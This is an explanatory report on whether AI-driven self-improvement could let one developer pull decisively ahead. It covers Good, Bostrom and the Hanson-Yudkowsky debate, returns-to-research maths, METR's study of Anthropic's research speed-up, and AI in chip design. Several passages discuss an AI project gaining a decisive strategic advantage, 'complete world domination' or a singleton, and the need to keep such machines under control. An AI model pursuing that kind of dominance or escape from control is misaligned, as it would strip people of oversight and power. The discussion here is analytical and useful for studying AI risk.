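# Competition among AI developers after AI begins to improve itself: head starts, resources, strategy and accidents

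## The question and the ideas behind it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable AI. Since about 2025 they have also used their own AI systems to help build the next ones, which raises the question of whether a head start could grow in a way it would not in ordinary commercial rivalry. Suppose one developer has an AI that designs better chips and AI models than the developer's staff can, and its rivals need another six months to get something as good. The leader's AI spends those six months working on a better AI and on the chips to run it. By the time the rivals have matched the leader's original AI, the leader may have made much more than six months of ordinary progress, and may keep pulling away. Or the rivals may catch up, because they copy what leaks out, because they have more chips, or because each further improvement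 is harder to find than the one before.

A six-month lead is realistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote at the end of November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The American frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable in the world, are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and the AI division of SpaceX, formerly the separate company xAI (Grok). DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. All of them depend on compute, the computing power they have for research, training new models and serving customers.

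A developer's lead can be measured in time or in capability. The head start is the number of months by which one developer reaches a given capability before another. The capability gap is the difference in ability between their best models on the same date. A six-month head start produces a small gap while models improve slowly and a large one once they improve fast, so rivals that stay exactly six months behind can still end up facing a much stronger competitor.

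### What "recursive self-improvement" means

In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. This can happen through software, when AI finds better algorithms and training methods and the resulting AI is better at finding more of them, using the same chips. It can also happen through hardware, when AI designs better chips or helps factories make more of them, and those chips run and train better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds a third route, in which better AI attracts investment that pays for more and better hardware, even if AI does none of the design work. Investment may well favour the developer with the most customers, who need not be the one whose AI is best at research.

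Some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job by itself, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the stricter definition, an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that the company is not there yet.

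OpenAI uses both the looser and the stricter sense. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes "progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and, separately, "full RSI", which the company does not yet know how to reach safely. OpenAI also has two milestones short of full RSI. It says it has already reached the first, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to reach the second, an automated "researcher", by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explains this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each Grok model "is built by the one before it", but that people were still involved. He thought full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

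Some of this disagreement is about what counts as self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By that standard every frontier developer already has self-improving AI, so nobody can be the first to get it, while by Anthropic's stricter standard nobody has it. A head start in self-improvement only makes sense under something like the strict meaning, or at least under some agreed degree of automation in between. The word "full" is useful for the strict case, in which the work needs no human.

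Favaro and Clark think the most likely near future is one in which AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. This stage may last a good while, and during it a company can stay ahead by having better researchers. Part of the speed-up is already measurable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Under full self-improvement, Favaro and Clark expect the pace to depend entirely on compute, or on how quickly the AI finds ways to use compute more efficiently. A company that reached full self-improvement second but had far more chips might then overtake the first.

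### Good's argument and Bostrom's definition

The idea that AI could improve itself goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

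Good gave a reason to expect a loop of self-improvement, but no reason to expect a fast one. If improvements get harder to find more quickly than the machines get better at finding them, each round yields less than the last and the intelligence explosion dies out. In this passage he also compared machines only with people, not with each other, so we can't tell from his argument whether it would matter if a rival finished its own ultraintelligent machine four months later.

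Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up that question half a century later in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He devoted one chapter to whether the front-running project would get one, and another to worlds in which several powerful AIs exist at once. According to a reader's summary of the book, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought a machine that reached strong superintelligence only months before any other might have long enough to stop the others from ever catching up. He calls the result a "singleton", a single power at the top with no rival.

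World domination is very hard to achieve, and how hard depends partly on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let somebody dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the dominant power might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible destruction without coming close to ruling the world.

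Competition between companies calls for a weaker concept than decisive strategic advantage. A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer contest the leader's position. A company could have one in the AI market without controlling anything else. A head start is far from certain to produce even this weaker kind of advantage; some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey, for instance, think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

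### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The fullest argument over whether one project could leap ahead took place on blogs in late 2008, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build one and outrun the rest of the world combined. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer.

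Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to take a set of tools that can improve one another, put them through many rounds of improvement, and keep the results secret. Once its costs are low enough, it suddenly expands and takes over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He granted that tools help to improve other tools, and that a group of them sometimes improves very quickly. But these bursts usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

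He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a team devoted to doing that. In 1968 the team, years ahead of everyone else, demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team broke up, and its tools never seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key ideas but lacked the thousands of small insights that most tools also need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AI minds taking over the world should be any more plausible.

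Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart was the wrong comparison. His precedent was the human brain, which gave one species dominance over the planet, and he said that farming set too low a standard. The difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helps a programmer edit text faster but doesn't make the programmer who designs the next mouse any smarter, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer.

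The two agreed on more than this suggests. Hanson drew up a list of factors that decide how far the best firm in a field outruns the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted every one of them. The gap tends to be wide when:

- competitors start with very different resources, or earlier wins help a firm to win again;
- quality depends on a few crucial choices, where Hanson's word was "lumpy", and not on many small ones;
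- competitors work for a long time before anyone scores the result.

The gap between the leader and its rivals tends to be narrow when firms need inputs from one another, when they share standards, and when information leaks. Early life seems to have wiped out every competing form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information becoming harder to contain.

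Hanson thought evidence about ordinary factors would settle the question: whether a few key insights account for most progress in AI, and whether a firm can keep them to itself. Yudkowsky thought the answer depended mostly on recursivity and the shape of the growth curve it produces, that is, on how much each round of self-improvement adds to the next. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any better than human teams with good tools.

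Developments since then partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Favaro and Clark write that "eureka" moments are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights. But they also say that AI now does this kind of work well, which makes his use of Engelbart look weaker than it did in 2008. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers may not need a large outside community to supply the small insights. The evidence so far on leaks and copying favours Hanson, since several companies have reached similar abilities within months of one another. But that evidence comes from partly automated research, in which people still choose what to work on, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once they no longer need to.

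### What a race could lead to

Competition in AI may have neither a finish line nor a winner, although politicians and executives usually describe it as a race. President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote. "Winning" can refer to at least three different outcomes.

One developer might win permanently if its AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it or catch up, until its lead becomes a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky feared this outcome. It also gives developers the strongest reason to hurry, because coming second would be worth almost nothing.

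Alternatively, the lead might keep changing hands. A developer gets ahead with a better training method or a larger data centre, gains customers and revenue for a few months, and is then overtaken, because being in front doesn't make staying in front much easier. When Favaro and Clark say that a pause by a single lab would mainly change who the front-runner is, they are thinking of rivals close enough to take over.

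The whole field might instead move together, with gaps too small to matter much. Leaks, shared chip suppliers, or an agreement among developers on how fast to go could cause this. If every frontier developer reached full self-improvement in the same quarter, there would be no winner, but the intelligence explosion would still be very fast.

On any single day these can look identical, with one company a few months ahead of the next. They differ in whether the gap grows over time and whether the same company stays ahead. Even the trend so far could mislead, because the lead might change hands for years while people direct the research and then stop changing hands once they no longer do. A lot would then depend on which developer happened to be ahead at that point.

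## How AI speeds up research on AI models

Software feedback is a form of AI self-improvement in which each model helps build a better one on the same chips. A head start of a few months would matter most if each round of improvement took less time than the last. That would require AI to do a large share of the research, and its growing skill would have to more than make up for the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

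### One round of the loop

Research at a frontier AI developer depends on code, and AI now writes most of it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase by May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality.

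Anthropic tests how well each new model runs experiments by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results don't mean that real training runs are now 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing successive models is more informative.

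Choosing which experiments to run has been harder for AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what came before, and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

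Anthropic took the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that AI is acquiring research judgement, but it also reported that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals. The test covered single steps in projects researchers had already chosen. Deciding which problems should get a large part of a company's compute for the next six months is a different skill and is hard to test.

With a clear goal, AI can also find new methods. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. However,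 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

The round ends when the developer trains its next model using the methods that worked, and the new model starts the next round. People still pick the problems, judge the results and approve the code, and each of these steps can delay the ones after it. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

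### Whether each round comes faster

Suppose research is fully automated and the stock of chips never grows. Software efficiency is the amount of AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the developer gets twice as much research done per month. But improvements usually get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first.

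The returns to research, written r, measure how these two effects compare. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. With efficiency S and total effort E, in suitable units:

S = E^r

For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it. But the AI researchers are now working twice as fast, so the time needed changes by half that factor:

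time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last. At double the speed, it takes 89% as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 35% more time. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. The difference builds up quickly. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

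| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | about 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | 87 months | about 27 years |

Ten doublings give a thousandfold improvement on the same chips. In the last row, progress never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to matter much in a race between companies.

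The growth in the top row can't go on forever either. If each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, the times add up to a finite total, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 55 months. The pattern must break before then, perhaps because r falls as methods get close to the best possible ones, or because a round can't go below a certain length. The second possibility is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought. The study argues that this kind of runaway growth is impossible unless the time to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, which can't happen if every new model needs at least a month of training. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with each generation improving on the last by a larger factor, but it would not become infinite on a particular date, though this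 difference would matter little to a rival three months behind.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how much research went into a field of software with how much its efficiency improved. If total research effort doubled twice while efficiency doubled three times, r was 1.5. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought put r for AI software at around 1.2, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. These best guesses fall on either side of 1, the dividing line between progress that slows down and progress that accelerates, and the plausible range includes both progress that quickly dies out and explosive growth.

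All these estimates have a deeper problem than their wide ranges. In the past, researchers and compute in AI grew together, so it's hard to separate what each contributed. In a software-only loop, the number of researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed the same.

### When researchers have to wait for chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research is limited by compute as well as by the number of researchers. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes compute. If a developer had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a tenth as much compute for experiments, and most would soon be waiting to run them.

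A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the cost. If a fraction a of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes no faster at all, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

If researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments, AI that does the thinking and coding ten times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

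People who expect fast feedback have two good replies. One is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. Someone who can guess which of twenty ideas will work, or test an idea on a small model first, gets more out of the same chips. Anthropic's next-step test supports this indirectly, since a model that avoids a researcher's wrong turns should waste fewer experiments, but the test compared suggestions and did not measure compute. The other reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can train twice as many such models.

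The second reply works less well for the most important experiments. Some methods do well on small models and fail on large ones, as happened with the supervision method that Claude's agents found, so a developer eventually has to test a method at close to full scale. If the developer uses its efficiency gains to build larger models, these tests will still take a lot of compute. It may then be able to run many more small experiments but still only a few decisive ones, and the speed of the loop would depend on how well small results predict large ones. Nobody outside the companies has good data on that.

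Factors other than chips also slow progress. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected to forecasts in which technical skill and capacity drive everything. He thought that steep competition between companies and countries was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025, and that AI development was still "a very human problem". He later called his view "lossy self-improvement", meaning that AI becomes central to building AI but friction removes part of the gain in each round. This view falls between predictions of an explosion and a fizzle, and it's probably the best description of what most developers have seen so far. It's unclear whether the losses will shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

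### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how AI speeds up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was about to slow it down.

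Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models; figures on training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency; records of how much staff used AI; and about fifteen interviews with key people. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no money for the work, as is its practice, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

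The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Since then the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year Anthropic made about two years of progress at its old pace.

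METR trusted this number less than the interval suggests. Most of the project's staff came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models strongly affect the estimate. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document Anthropic published with that model, gave a lower estimate of 1.7 without the newest models, and METR attributed its own higher figure to them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders who had only the public models could reasonably have missed the change, and some experts did. Ryan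 Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not grown any faster than before, so extra chips did not explain the speed-up. As Luisa Rodriguez describes METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a trove of new data or a big research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR therefore guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it called the guess very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 1.9 times with it.

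Given the formula for r, a year of doubled speed is surprising, and METR similarly wrote that it had not expected a marked acceleration. If a developer doubled its research staff overnight and then kept growing at the old rate, progress would jump, then gradually return to its former pace as total effort to date caught up with the larger staff. To stay at double speed for a year, with compute growing no faster than before, Anthropic needed another input that kept growing. AI help that improves every few months would fit.

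Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon count for more. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. The study is therefore about partial automation, and the worked example with r does not yet apply directly to Anthropic.

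METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This finding is the best evidence so far against the compute objection, but METR trusted this part of its work least, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published version, and METR disclosed that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been removed. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to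 verify, but defended them as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. However, METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would also have been unlikely to publish such an awkward finding while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

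### Doubts about the index and the cause

AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, which may be the tasks on which AI is improving fastest. Models also score near the maximum on many of the underlying tests, so those tests can't measure how much better a new model is. METR's figures ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its analysis choices. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reported. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than others do, which would explain the gap.

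METR also thought Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. It noted that the pace could instead be understated, because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version that fits well has a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A larger model is a one-off gain, so on this reading AI assistance explains less of the rise. dprkay agreed with METR, though, that a jump alone can't explain the data.

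Coding agents may not have caused Anthropic's speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had gone through much the same change a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, then followed a straight line. That was when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by having a model practise on very large numbers of problems with checkable answers. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress showed no such break in 2024, but it sped up by about the same amount in late 2025 and has also followed a roughly straight line since. So perhaps Anthropic just adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

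Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly supports this. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's position is also partly compatible with this, because METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

The shape of the curve should eventually help to decide whether a new training method or feedback is the better explanation. A new training method makes the curve steeper once, while feedback should keep making it steeper for as long as AI keeps taking over more of the work. A year of data on a handful of models can't show the difference reliably. OpenAI also relies on its own AI for research, but by nostalgebraist's account it has had one speed-up rather than two. This makes the case for feedback weaker than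 it appears from the headline figure of 1.9. It doesn't refute METR, which saw Anthropic's figures on algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

### How a twelvefold gain can mean a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated about 12 times in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

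METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them without much thought and one person's productivity isn't the company's. METR had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in May, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing how badly people judge their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, if the fourfold claim were literally true, Anthropic would have to find its AI as useful as having every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay called this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, from shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

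Not everyone thinks the staff are exaggerating that much. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if engineers really merge eight times as much code of the same quality, then under any of the standard economic models a researcher's total output must have more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and equal quality is a strong assumption.

Even if people work 12 times faster on the tasks they had in mind, the company may speed up much less. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work goes 12 times faster and the other 45% doesn't speed up, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. The other 45% would include waiting for training runs, reviewing code and deciding what to do next. The figures for code, individual staff and the company measure different things, so they don't contradict one another.

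In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data on how AI performs on actual research work inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts rest on METR's best-known measure, the length of the longest tasks that AI completes with a given reliability, where length is the time a person would need. On test tasks, that length has recently doubled about every four months. On OpenAI's internal work, the length of tasks that AI finished 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, so this is not a direct test of METR's result. Real projects are messy, and often nobody can say exactly what counts as success. AI can improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while lagging on messy ones, and a developer can still get a lot of research out of the well-specified tasks.

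Small differences in the overall figure already have practical consequences. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and has promised stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development before reaching it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a clear gain in research speed from AI that still fell short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed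 that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Amdahl's law also suggests that the next steps in automation could speed up research more than the earlier ones. The company that works 12 times faster on 55% of its research moves about twice as fast overall. If AI took over half of the remaining work at the same speed, the company would move about 3.5 times as fast, and if AI then took over half of what was left, about 5.4 times as fast. Much of the remaining work is choosing and judging experiments, so gains in research judgement may speed up the loop more than another increase in the amount of code.

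## How AI speeds up the design and making of chips

A developer whose AI researchers are short of compute could also use AI to improve chips. This takes longer than improving software, because a better training method can run on existing chips the day it is ready, while a better chip helps only after companies manufacture, package and install it by the thousand.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI self-improvement into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. In chip technology, AI helps to make each chip more powerful through better designs or manufacturing methods. In chip production, AI helps to make more chips, which eventually requires building more factories. The gains multiply, so if software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips each double, effective compute increases eightfold. The delays range from days or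 weeks for software to years for a new factory.

### From specification to data centre

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and with how much power. Architects decide which blocks it needs and how data moves between them. Engineers write code that describes the circuits, and others simulate the code to find errors. Layout engineers turn the code into a physical arrangement of transistors and wires, and send the layout to a factory. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. A packaging plant cuts out the chips and joins them to their memory, and the data centre's owner installs them.

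Designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, costs more than $400 million and occupies hundreds of people, according to *Design Conductor* by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), who build chip-design agents at a company called Verkor. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives the same time range in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, and puts the average cost at $600–650 million for chips made with 3-nanometre technology. It attributes roughly 50–70% of that cost to human labour, the part AI could most directly replace.

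The times for single stages below are rough estimates. The design stages overlap, so they add up to more than the total.

| Stage | Rough time | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–6 months | Proposes and compares options, usually under human direction |
| Logic design | 6–12 months | Writes nearly all the code in research projects |
| Checking | 12–24 months, alongside other stages | Writes tests and fixes errors, but simulations still take time |
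| Layout | 6–12 months | Places large blocks in hours |
| Manufacture | 3–5 months | Little |
| Packaging and final tests | 1–3 months | Little |
| Installation | 2–4 months | Little |

Checking often takes more than half of a chip's design budget, according to Krishna and colleagues, because a company can't send out a patch for a faulty circuit. It has to correct the layout, buy new masks (the stencils that a factory prints from) and manufacture the chip again. One set of masks for the 2-nanometre generation costs more than $30 million.

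### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Layout was the first stage where a frontier developer used AI on its own AI chips. AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, treats layout as a game. It first practises on blocks from earlier chips. To lay out a new chip, it starts with an empty grid, places the large blocks of a circuit one at a time, and gets a score for the finished layout based on wire length and crowding. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that this takes hours, compared with weeks or months for people.

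Google used AlphaChip to lay out 10 blocks of one version of its own AI chip, the TPU, then 15 blocks of the next version and 25 of the one after that, Trillium. AlphaChip's layouts had wires 3.2% shorter than those of Google's experts in the first of these versions and 6.2% shorter in Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Shorter wires generally save power and let signals arrive sooner.

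Other specialists doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing tools. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older techniques beat it. Igor Markov, a specialist in layout software, drew on that work and an unpublished internal Google study in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes small random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

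AlphaChip's two lead creators and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that the San Diego group had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. They compared skipping the practice to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They added that Markov had co-written the unpublished Google study without disclosing it, and worked for a company that sells competing tools. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it a second time and let it stand with an addendum.

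The San Diego group has since repeated its tests to meet these objections. Its revised study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), started from the pre-trained model that Google had released, doubled the training time and added tests with more modern technology. Simulated annealing still gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, although AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts came out ahead in five of six cases. For one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial tool fewer than three.

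Google keeps its TPU circuits secret, so outsiders can't test AlphaChip on the blocks it was built for. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but licence terms forbid them to publish the comparison in full. Google uses AlphaChip for a growing number of blocks in its chips, which is decent evidence that its engineers find the tool useful, and weaker evidence that no other tool would have done as well.

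The dispute matters less for head starts than its intensity suggests. Even by Google's own figures, the wires are a few per cent shorter and the time saved is weeks or months on one step of a process that lasts years.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on any problem where a computer can score the answer. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The new circuit passed correctness checks, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

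According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made that part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments, where experts had needed weeks. Google could use the faster code on the TPUs it already had, but the better circuit could help only once Google had made and installed a new generation of chips.

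By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These examples show that AI is helping to improve the chips used for AI, but not by how much, because Google has not published the share of a TPU's improvement that comes from AI.

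### Agents that design whole processors

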